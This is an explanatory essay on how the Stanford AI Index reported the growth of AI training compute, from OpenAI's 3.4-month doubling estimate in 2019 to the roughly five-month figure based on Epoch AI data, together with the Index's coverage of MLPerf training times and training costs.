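# How the Stanford AI Index reported the growth of training compute, 2019 to 2025

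## How training compute is measured, and OpenAI's 3.4-month estimate

The AI Index is a yearly statistical report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). A steering committee with members from universities and companies directs it. Its staff gather data on research output, investment, jobs, legislation and the technical performance of AI systems from many outside organisations. The idea came out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, another Stanford project. Governments and newspapers cite the report widely, so its figures tend to be repeated elsewhere.

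The Stanford AI Index reports how fast the computation used to train AI models is growing. The 2019 edition gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, a figure from the AI company OpenAI. By 2025 the Index gave about five months, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. The two figures describe different sets of models over different years, so the longer doubling time does not necessarily mean that growth slowed.

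The AI Index series began in 2017. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) came out in December 2019. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page lists no edition for 2020, and the fourth edition, the *2021 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2021), came out in March 2021. A new edition then appeared every spring: *The 2022 AI Index* (Stanford HAI, 2022) on 16 March 2022, the *2023 AI Index* (Stanford HAI, 2023) on 3 April 2023, and the seventh and eighth editions in April 2024 and April 2025.

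### Units and doubling times

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run. Developers often train a system several times while they settle choices such as the number of layers, but papers seldom report those earlier runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) therefore recorded only the final run in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. A training-compute figure is thus a lower bound on the compute a developer used to get a model to work.

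Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and a petaFLOP is 10^15 of them. OpenAI and the 2019 edition of the Index used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day (86,400 seconds), or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Like the kilowatt-hour, it multiplies a rate by a time to give an amount. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly six million petaflop/s-days.

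Reports of growth usually give a doubling time, which is how long a quantity growing at a constant rate takes to double. If the doubling time is T months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year.

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 3.4 months | about 11.5 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times |
| 5.6 months | 4.4 times |
| 6 months | 4 times |
| 24 months | 1.4 times |

The formula can also be inverted, so a yearly growth factor g corresponds to a doubling time of 12 / log2(g) months. Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth over several years. Over five years, compute grows by a factor of roughly 200,000 if it doubles every 3.4 months, but by about 4,100 if it doubles every 5 months.

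### Largest runs, notable models and installed chips

A growth rate for "AI compute" can refer to at least three quantities.

One measure is the size of the largest training runs, the models that used the most compute for their time. OpenAI set out to measure this group, which is the natural choice for studying what the best-funded developers can do. In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues cautioned against fitting a trend to record-setting models because a few outliers are likely to dominate the result. In their data, the trend in records after 2015 was noticeably slower with two Go-playing systems from DeepMind included than with them left out.

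Another measure is the training compute of notable models, which Epoch AI selects because they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited. An influential model that needed very little compute counts as much as one that needed a lot. This sample is larger and steadier, but its trend line describes typical important work and can be far below the frontier.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives both rates from the same database over the same period, 2010 to May 2024, so the difference between them comes from which models are counted. Training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year for notable models and 5.3 a year for models that ranked among the ten largest when they came out. The doubling times are 5.9 and 5.0 months, and the 90% confidence intervals for the annual growth factors (3.7 to 4.6 and 4.9 to 5.7) do not overlap.

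Installed compute capacity is the combined computing power of the AI chips in existence, rather than the compute used for any particular model. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) used Epoch AI's chip data to estimate that the world's installed NVIDIA computing power doubled every 9.8 months between January 2019 and October 2024, or grew about 2.3 times a year. Growth has been faster lately, with the global stock of AI compute tripling in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Sales of new chips add to this stock. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of the computing power sold each quarter at nine months.

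The compute used in training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while, because a developer can put a larger share of the available chips on one model or run them for longer. OpenAI chose to measure compute per model rather than the capacity of the biggest data centre because the two could grow at different rates. Limits on how many chips could usefully work on one model at once had kept training runs well below what existing hardware allowed.

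### OpenAI's 2018 analysis

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's *AI and compute* on 16 May 2018. They reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown exponentially since 2012, with a doubling time that the page now gives as 3.4 months. Their starting point was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made deep learning popular. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, in the roughly five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind published in 2017.

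The line is fitted to 15 systems. To qualify, a result had to be relatively well known, to have used a lot of compute for its time, and to come with enough information for an estimate. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, so choosing the systems required judgement. DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing system, fits the second condition badly, because it came after AlexNet but used roughly two hundred times less compute, about 0.000027 petaflop/s-days. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months*, a press report from the day after publication, quoted the journalist Dave Gershgorn on how much of an outlier DQN was. A very low point near the start of a series makes the fitted line steeper.

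OpenAI also listed some recent results that had used modest amounts of compute, but left them out of the trend. One was the original Transformer from 2017, the network design behind today's language models, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. A sample of notable models would have to include both the Transformer and AlphaGo Zero, which came out the same year and took more than 1,600 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's figures.

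Few papers at the time stated their training compute, so Amodei and Hernandez had to estimate it, and they had two ways of doing so. The first was to count operations. A training example passes forward through the network to produce an answer and then backward to adjust the network's weights, and the two passes together cost about three times the forward pass alone. The total is therefore the number of multiply-and-add steps in a forward pass, times two (a multiplication and an addition count separately), times three, times the number of examples, times the number of passes through the data. For AlexNet:

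1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 470 petaFLOP ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

(The rounded inputs in fact multiply out to 486 petaFLOP, a difference of no importance here.)

The second way works from the hardware. It multiplies the number of graphics processors (GPUs) by their peak speed, by the training time, and by the fraction of peak speed that they probably reached. OpenAI usually assumed a third, from its own experience. AlexNet's developers had written that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 cards, which gives:

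2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two answers differ by about 7%. OpenAI used operation counts for most of the systems and GPU time for a significant minority, and worked out both where it could as a check. Its appendix gives several such pairs, all in petaflop/s-days:

| System | Task | Counting operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
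| Seq2Seq | translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 | speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | automated network design | 22 | 31 |

The largest disagreement is about 40%, well within the factor of 2 to 3 that OpenAI was aiming for. Other entries needed more guesswork. For Google's translation system, OpenAI started from a published run and scaled it up about 32-fold, because the production version had used between 100 and 1,000 times more data but made one pass through it instead of ten. The architecture-search entry adds up the training of 12,800 candidate networks, so it is hard to count as a single final run.

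Such errors would not change the doubling time very much. If the estimate for AlphaGo Zero were off by a factor of three, the error would be 1.6 doublings out of 18. The growth rate between the two endpoints would shift by about 9%, giving a doubling time between 3.1 and 3.7 months. The choice of systems and the sample's end year are much larger sources of doubt than the arithmetic.

Amodei and Hernandez attributed some of the growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the results used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100. After that, new training methods and Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, made even larger training runs possible. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, told Synced that the chart showed only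 the increasing resources available to researchers, who will use whatever they can get. His objection bears on OpenAI's further suggestion that compute per model is a good guide to how powerful the best models are, but it doesn't affect the estimated growth rate.

### The revisions and the 2019 addendum

OpenAI later changed the opening paragraph of its post. The original paragraph gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with 18 months for Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially. The current version gives 3.4 months, and two years for Moore's Law. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which the forecasting group AI Impacts published a day after OpenAI's post, preserves the original wording.

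The first change looks like rounding. The original caption to OpenAI's chart, which AI Impacts also reproduced, gave the fitted line's doubling time as 3.43 months, so the underlying estimate may not have changed. The second change, from 18 months to two years for Moore's Law, affected the comparison more. By OpenAI's calculation, Moore's Law would have produced a 12-fold increase over the same period with an 18-month doubling time, but only a 7-fold increase with a two-year one. The "seven times" in the title of Hao's (2019) MIT Technology Review article that November, *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster*, matches 24 months divided by 3.4, whereas the original numbers would have given about five.

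Hao was writing about an addendum that Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had just published. It extended the analysis back to 1959 and the perceptron, an early neural network. Sevilla and colleagues count ten older papers in it. Sastry and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in step with Moore's Law, and that the field's well-known booms and busts in funding barely showed in the trend. Old papers often omit details of the computers involved, so for these points they aimed only at the right order of magnitude. Such errors matter less over half a century, because the period contains about 26 doublings and a tenfold error at one end amounts to a little over three of them. Sevilla and colleagues later got a similar answer, a doubling time of 21 months, from 19 models published between 1952 and 2009.

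The addendum describes the modern era as running from 2012 "to now", but its chart has the same 15 modern systems as before. The latest is AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, from December 2017. The 3.4-month figure was therefore already about two years out of date when the 2019 AI Index, with Clark on its steering committee, printed it a month after the addendum.

Both times, OpenAI was cautious about predicting the future. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez wrote that past trends could not show how long this one would last, and that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run. But they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. They believed the largest runs then used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world's hardware budget was $1 trillion a year, so "absolute limits remain far away".

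Growth at OpenAI's estimated rate would reach its limits fairly soon. Spending on hardware that starts at $5 million and doubles every 3.4 months reaches $1 trillion in five years, or in a little under six if the price of computation halves every two years. OpenAI wrote of the trend continuing for "several more years", and called the future of compute use very uncertain in the 2019 addendum. Lohn and Musser judged in *AI and Compute*, a later brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that growth at OpenAI's rate could not last long and might already be slowing.

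## The 2019 edition and the growth of the largest training runs

The 2019 edition of the Index gave OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time in two places, with different wording. The longer version is on pages 65 and 66 of the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), under the heading "Computational Capacity" in the technical chapter. There the editors reported that the compute used in "the largest AI training runs" had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a net increase of 300,000 times. They credited OpenAI with the idea that AI had gone through two eras, before and after 2012, and printed a chart for each. They also reproduced OpenAI's description of its methods almost word for word.

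The shorter version is a bullet in the highlights on page 5. Perrault and colleagues wrote that AI results had tracked Moore's Law until 2012, and added, "Post-2012, compute has been doubling every 3.4 months." The bullet doesn't mention OpenAI or the largest runs, so someone who read only the highlights could reasonably have taken "compute" to mean the computation behind AI research in general, or even the world's stock of AI chips. Both passages omit the end date of the data, December 2017. Jack Clark, a steering committee member and co-author of OpenAI's addendum, was in a position to know that date.

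Four days after the edition came out on 11 December, *2019 AI Report Tracks Profound Growth* (Klein, 2019), written for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, quoted the bullet under the subheading "Outpacing Moore's Law", again without mentioning OpenAI or the largest runs. In a summary in early 2020, the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger went further, writing that AI *performance* had doubled every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months since, "advancing by more than 300,000x".

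That is a different claim, as a figure in the Index's own chapter shows. The error rate of automatic image labelling on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell about tenfold, from 28% in 2010 to less than 3% in 2016, while the compute in the largest runs rose more than ten-thousandfold between 2012 and 2016 alone. Wladawsky-Berger also attributed the growth largely to specialised chips, whereas OpenAI had given more weight to developers using many chips at once.

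### The arithmetic up to December 2019

A 300,000-fold rise is 18.2 doublings. At 3.4 months each, these take 62 months, the time from AlexNet in September 2012 to late November 2017. The chapter's two numbers are therefore consistent only if the period ends in late 2017, but the Index came out two years later and its sentence had no end date. Doubling every 3.4 months for the seven years from the end of 2012 to the end of 2019 would give a rise of about 27 million-fold.

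*60 years of AI compute Moore's Law* (2019), a blog post from the week after the Index was published, puts the increase in compute since 2012 at about 10,000,000-fold. The figure appears in a passage attributed to page 65 of the Index, but the chapter gives 300,000-fold. Extending the 3.4-month doubling time from AlexNet to the spring of 2019 gives roughly ten million.

The real increase was much smaller than OpenAI's trend line implied. In Epoch AI's *Compute trend post 2010*, a table of models with their estimated training compute, the largest run before the Index came out is AlphaStar, DeepMind's October 2019 system for playing the video game StarCraft II. It used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 230,000 times as much as AlexNet. A run on the trend line would have used more than 100 times as much compute as AlphaStar. By OpenAI's estimates, AlphaGo Zero was still the largest run at that point,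 at about 300,000 times AlexNet. "300,000 times since 2012" was therefore a fair description of the largest run as of December 2019, but compute had not doubled every 3.4 months up to that date.

### GPT-3 and later models

The next test of the 3.4-month doubling time was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's fifteen and argued that growth had stalled soon after OpenAI's post. As Sevilla and colleagues report, he found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. With a 3.4-month doubling time, compute would have grown by a factor of about 550 in the 31 months between the two models.

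GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, while the trend line stood at more than 700,000 by May 2020. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a post on the same question, nevertheless said that the trend "held steady", because GPT-3 had reached the predicted range of thousands of petaflop/s-days. But AlphaGo Zero had already passed 1,600 in 2017.

The table below covers a longer period, starting with AlexNet. Its compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 that is usually estimated at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The last column gives the average doubling time of training compute from AlexNet to each model.

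| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Actual rise since AlexNet | Rise at a 3.4-month doubling | Doubling time since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system | Sept 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 14,000 | 18,000 | 3.5 months |
| AlphaStar | Oct 2019 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 230,000 | 34 million | 4.8 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 660,000 | 140 million | 4.8 months |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5 million | 12 billion | 5.1 months |
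| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 80 million | 2 trillion | 5.3 months |

A calculation from two points depends heavily on both. AlexNet is a reasonable starting point, though, because the largest earlier system in Epoch AI's table, from July 2012, used only slightly more compute.

The last row is the most extreme. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and doubling that every 3.4 months until May 2024 gives about 10^30 FLOP, some 30,000 times more than GPT-4o used. GPT-4o was not the largest model of its time, but using a larger one barely narrows the gap. Epoch AI estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At the 3.4-month rate, a run the size of Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have arrived in early 2021. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026.

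Even when projected from GPT-3, a 3.4-month doubling time overestimates the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, by a factor of about 14. Epoch AI found that growth of four times a year from the same starting point gives 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of two of its estimate for GPT-4.

### One trend that slowed, or two trends

Sevilla and colleagues tried to work out why their growth rate was so much lower than OpenAI's. They first refitted OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, with 31 models instead of 15, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's figure was about right for that period. Extending the period to February 2022 lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months.

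They also divided the models into two groups. "Large-scale" models used exceptionally large amounts of compute for their time, starting with an early version of AlphaGo in 2015. The rest were "regular-scale".

| Models | Period | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| All | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 4.5 | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| All | Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.8 |
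| Regular-scale | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 4.5 | 3.2 to 7.8 |
| Regular-scale | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 4.2 | 3.1 to 6.0 |
| Large-scale | Sept 2015 to Dec 2017 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.5 |
| Large-scale | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 8.7 | 5.4 to 14.6 |
| Large-scale | Sept 2015 to Feb 2022 | 10.7 | 7.8 to 27.2 |

Sevilla and colleagues offered two readings of these numbers. One is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The other is that a few rich companies started a separate trend in late 2015, far above the rest of the field. On that reading, OpenAI's line was steep because it joined small early systems to much larger later ones, and growth among regular-scale models never slowed.

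They favoured two trends, partly because a single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017 and partly because budgets had jumped. They acknowledged that the division was weak because they had picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold to match. Other thresholds made little difference, giving doubling times between 10.3 and 11.6 months for large-scale models since 2016, but the interval on the 10.7-month figure extends past two years.

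Which reading is right hardly matters for the Index's sentence, because the chapter was about the largest training runs, and those grew more slowly after 2017 under both readings.

In the table, the doubling time for the whole period is 5.7 months, longer than the 3.7 and 4.5 months for its two halves. This is possible only because the fitted line drops where the halves meet, from about 10^21 FLOP at the end of the earlier years to 5 × 10^19 at the start of the later ones. The large-scale models show a similar drop, from 3 × 10^23 to 10^22.

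AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master probably explain much of this. Their training runs were far larger than any others in 2017. In a single trend, they fall at the end of OpenAI's period and pull the line up, which makes later growth look like stagnation. In a separate trend for large-scale models, they fall near the start and flatten the line. For record-setting models from 2016 to 2022, the paper's table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with the two systems and 7.5 months without them, though its text gives one year instead of 8.5 months.

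Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with three times as much data and found strong evidence that growth among top-ten models slowed around 2018, even after excluding both AlphaGo systems. Since then, training compute grew 4.2 times a year without those systems (doubling every 5.8 months) and 3.3 times a year with them (doubling about every 7 months). The AlphaGo systems therefore affect the size of the slowdown but don't fully explain it. The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

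Epoch AI's current table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/200 of OpenAI's estimate. The reason is unclear, but Epoch AI noted in 2024 that most of the system's compute went into simulating games to generate training data, and leaving out that compute might explain the lower figure.

With the lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, close to the 550 that the trend implied, and Lyzhov's comparison no longer shows a stall. But this is because AlphaGo Zero now falls below the trend line. Measured from AlexNet, GPT-3 still used about 200 times less compute than the trend implied. In the same table, the record for training compute rose by only about a third in the almost three years after Google's translation system set it in September 2016, until the chip company NVIDIA published a language model trained with 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP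 in September 2019. On these numbers, the slowdown began before OpenAI published its post.

### Whether cost would end the trend

Some of OpenAI's readers had expected the trend to end because nobody could pay for it. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary runs, at about $10 million. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a given amount of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey's formula contains a small slip, and the correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings his limits forward by a few months.)

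He then asked how much anyone might spend on one experiment. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of roughly $20 billion a year, and spending all of it would let a company follow the trend for another 3.5 to 4.5 years. The United States government had spent about 1% of GDP on the Manhattan Project. The same share in 2018 would have been $200 billion, enough for 5 to 6 years. New hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper than expected would add 3 or 4 years. Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected it to continue for five years, a prediction Carey called bold.

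The extrapolation to 2024 is unrealistic. Under the same assumptions, a run of 10^30 FLOP that May would have cost between about $2 trillion and $20 trillion, more than OpenAI's $1 trillion estimate of the whole world's yearly hardware budget. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* made a similar point with a simpler projection, in which the price of a run on the trend line passes $10 billion in 2024 if hardware does not improve.

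Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it ended well before it reached his limits. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These come from different people using different methods, but they are no sign that developers had run out of money by 2020. Carey had presented his dates as upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner, for example if AI research proved less economically useful than people hoped.

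Sevilla and colleagues suggested other possible explanations for the slower growth: the global chip shortage that began in 2020, the difficulty of splitting very large models across many machines, limited budgets, and companies training large models without publishing them. The shortage came too late to explain a slowdown that started around 2018. Epoch AI thought it plausible that early deep-learning experiments had been small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly to about 10^22 FLOP but needed large dedicated clusters to go further. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation, but it fits the timing better.

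In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel drew a different lesson from the cost problem. He pointed out that if compute had been growing faster than anyone realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than people thought, and the growth was also less sustainable. Many people had instead taken OpenAI's chart as a sign that very capable AI would come sooner. In other fields, such as drug development, people usually treat fast-rising research spending as a bad sign. Garfinkel added that the data covered only the best-funded projects, and would be a poor guide to future progress if progress depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher. The Index hid this limitation when it dropped the word "largest" from its bullet.

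A reply called *On AI and Compute* accepted that the trend would soon stop, but asked what would follow if AI systems had overtaken the brain's computing power by then. It used Carey's estimate that simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which is in the middle of a range that covers many orders of magnitude. Carey expected the trend to reach that amount within 3.5 years, by the start of 2022. Growth has been slower than OpenAI's trend, and training runs came close to that amount only years later, with Grok 4 at nearly six million petaflop/s-days.

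### A record of the past

In the Index's defense, it described the past and made no forecast, so it would be unfair to judge it by the size of later models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4o. Perrault and colleagues wrote that its purpose was to track and present data, and the 2019 edition's passages on compute do not project the 3.4-month doubling time forward. OpenAI, their source, had warned that past trends could not show how long this one would last.

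But the defence doesn't cover 2018 and 2019. In a report dated December 2019, "has been doubling" also describes those two years, and OpenAI's modern data included no systems from either. The Index also aimed to help policymakers and journalists "develop intuitions" about AI, and people naturally use a current growth rate to think about what comes next. Writing "between 2012 and 2017" would have limited the sentence to the years the data covered.

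## Time and cost to train a fixed model in the 2021 and 2022 editions

After the 2019 edition, the Index stopped reporting the 3.4-month doubling time. The technical chapter of the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) gives no growth rate for training compute in its main text or appendix. The highlights of the other chapters don't give one either, and the research highlights cover publications and conferences. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) does not give the 3.4-month figure in its highlights, in its research chapter, which covers publications, patents, conferences and software libraries, or in its hardware section, which covers training times, chip counts and costs.

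The editors did not explain the change in any of these places. In its introduction to the 2021 edition, the AI Index (2021) listed the changes it had made after surveying more than 140 readers: a longer technical chapter, more data on diversity and ethics, and more comparisons between countries. The list does not include compute. Growth in the largest training runs had slowed after 2017, but the editors did not give that as a reason.

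The measures that remained in the 2021 and 2022 editions were the time and cost of training one kind of model to a set accuracy. The 2019 edition had also included them, about fifteen pages before the 3.4-month figure.

### DAWNBench and MLPerf

DAWNBench, a Stanford project, collected results from teams that trained an image classifier on ImageNet to 93% top-5 accuracy, meaning the right label was among the model's five best guesses for 93% of test images. In its 2019 edition, the AI Index reported that the shortest training time on public cloud computers fell from about three hours in October 2017 to about 88 seconds in July 2019. The lowest cost fell from $2,323 in October 2017 to about $12 in September 2018. The $2,323 system took more than 13 days to train, so the time and cost series start from different systems. The cost of training a reading-comprehension model also fell, from $8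 to 57 cents by December 2018.

The 88-second result came from MLPerf, a competition that the organisation MLCommons has run since December 2018. Entrants train the same network design to a set accuracy, and the fastest system wins. MLPerf counts only the model's first guess, so the 2019 edition was comparing two different accuracy measures, as noted under its chart. The 88-second figure may also be an error. The 2021 edition gives the 2019 record as 1.3 minutes, or 78 seconds, and it would be easy to misread 1.28 minutes as one minute and 28 seconds.

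DAWNBench's data ended in March 2020. The appendix to the 2021 chapter recommends MLPerf instead, as "the most reliable and updated source for AI compute measurements". Here "compute measurements" means the time and hardware needed for a given job, which is not what OpenAI had measured.

The MLPerf image-classification job trains ResNet-50, a network that needs about 4 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, roughly five times as many as AlexNet. For 90 passes through 1.2 million images, the same as for AlexNet, OpenAI's counting method gives about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. GPT-3 used about 120,000 times as much. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports that the required accuracy rose from 74.9% to 75.9% between the first two rounds, which made the job slightly harder, but the job does not grow when developers elsewhere train larger models.

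### More chips for fewer seconds

The 2021 AI Index reported the best MLPerf time for training on ImageNet and the number of chips used. Multiplying the two gives the total chip time.

| Round | Best time | Chips | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 6.2 minutes | 640 | 3,970 |
| June 2019 | 1.3 minutes | 1,024 | 1,330 |
| July 2020 | 47 seconds | 4,096 | 3,210 |

Between 2018 and 2020 the record training time fell by a factor of 7.9, while the number of chips used rose by a factor of 6.4. Total chip time fell by about a fifth, so most of the speed-up came from dividing the work among more chips.

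The two halves of the period were very different, though. From 2018 to 2019, the time fell almost fivefold with only 1.6 times as many chips, as the winning system changed from GPUs to Google's TPUs. Over the next year, four times as many chips cut the time by only 40%, so total chip time went up again. (If the 47 seconds is another slip, for 0.47 minutes, the 2020 total would be about 1,930 chip-minutes, still well below 2018.)

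Equal numbers of chip-minutes can represent different amounts of computation, because some chips do more arithmetic per minute than others and chips in a large system spend part of their time waiting for each other. But the 2020 record needed no more chip time than the 2018 one. Both were small jobs. The 2020 total equals one chip running for a little over two days.

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* recommends reporting a system's size along with its speed, because training systems differ by orders of magnitude in cost and power use. It also compares the fastest 16-chip entries from the first two MLPerf rounds, which removes the effect of adding chips.

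The 2021 chapter's highlights make the broader claim that companies were "investing increasingly large amounts of computational resources" to train computer vision systems faster than ever. The MLPerf results support this if "resources" means the number of chips working at once. They do not show that companies were using more compute per model, because 4,096 chips for 47 seconds is less chip time than 640 chips for 6.2 minutes. The results also come from a competition, so they are weak evidence of how companies trained the vision systems in their products.

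The statement may still have been true of other vision systems. The AI Index noted that researchers were getting higher ImageNet accuracy by first training on extra photographs, and credited some of the progress in image generation to more computation. But the chapter gives no compute figures for either.

The 2022 edition extended the MLPerf series to 2021, when the best image-classification training time was 13.8 seconds, 27 times faster than in 2018. It also reported that, across all MLPerf tasks, the average number of chips in the top systems had risen about sevenfold, compared with 3.5-fold for all entrants. If the number of chips used for image classification also rose sevenfold, better chips and software would account for the remaining factor of about four.

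### Falling costs and rising budgets

The AI Index (2022) reported on its summary page that the cost of training an image classifier had fallen by 63.6% since 2018 and that training times had improved by 94.4%. These figures don't quite match the chapter, where training time fell from 6.2 minutes to 13.8 seconds, an improvement of 96.3%. The chapter also describes the fall in cost since 2017 as "a factor of 223", although its prices give a factor of 242.

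These discrepancies matter less than the choice of starting year.

| Edition | Earlier cost | Later cost | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2,323 (October 2017) | $12 (September 2018) | 194-fold |
| 2021 | $1,100 (October 2017) | $7.43 (2020) | 148-fold |
| 2022, chapter | $1,112.60 (2017) | $4.59 (2021) | 242-fold |
| 2022, headline | about $12.60 (2018, implied) | $4.59 (2021) | 2.7-fold |

The 2018 price implied by the headline is close to the $12 in the 2019 edition, so most of the fall since 2017 happened in the first year. The cost halved about every six months when measured from 2017, but only about every two years when measured from 2018. The six-month figure is similar to some estimates of how fast training compute doubled, but only by coincidence.

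The cost of a training run is the number of operations multiplied by the price of each one. A fixed job becomes cheaper when operations cost less or better methods need fewer of them. This drop in cost doesn't measure how many operations developers use for their largest models. Cheaper operations let a developer train a larger model for the same money, and the developer may also decide to spend more.

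*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites both the Index's figures for the falling cost of training an ImageNet classifier and an estimate that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Language models also became cheaper to reproduce. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. These falling costs are useful for studying how quickly a capability spreads to developers with smaller budgets.

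Spending on leading models, by contrast, rose. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that the cost of the final training run grew about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.3 to 3.6. For six large-scale systems from September 2016 to May 2022, the cost grew more slowly, by about 1.6 times a year, though the interval runs from 1.3 to 2.5. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites a later estimate by Cottier and colleagues that total training costs, including research staff, rose 2.4 times a year. At that rate, costs would grow about 14-fold in three years, whereas the cost of the ImageNet job fell by almost two-thirds over the three years to 2021.

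### GPT-3 and the 2023 edition

The 2021 edition described GPT-3, the largest language model of its time, as having 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and being trained on 570 gigabytes of text. It was more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. The editors wrote that GPT-3 was so expensive to train that only a few organisations could afford such models, but they gave no figure for its cost or compute.

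Parameters and gigabytes are not enough to work out training compute, which also depends on how much text passes through the model. A developer may use some documents several times and others only in part. GPT-3 processed about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, during training. Each token takes roughly one multiply-and-add step per parameter in the forward pass, so OpenAI's counting method gives:

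175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens × 2 × 3 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This agrees closely with Epoch AI's estimate of 3.1 × 10^23. OpenAI had also published a compute figure in its GPT-3 paper, from which the Index adapted its chart of the model's performance. The 2022 edition likewise described language models by size. In a passage on toxic language, it compared a 2021 model with 280 billion parameters to a 2018 model with 117 million.

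The Index continued to include MLPerf results. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* found that the best image-classification systems trained about 32 times faster than in 2018, but that progress had slowed slightly. The record time fell by only about a sixth in a year, to 11.4 seconds, and the largest number of chips in any entry fell from 4,320 to 4,216. Yet Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, had used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3, published two years earlier. MLPerf's image-classification times therefore showed little about how fast the largest training runs were growing.

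The 2023 edition of the AI Index reported that the computing speed available per dollar had doubled every 1.5 years since 2003, and that this had made larger training runs easier. It also brought back a series on training compute, this time using Epoch AI's data.

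## Notable models and the five-month doubling in the 2023 to 2025 editions

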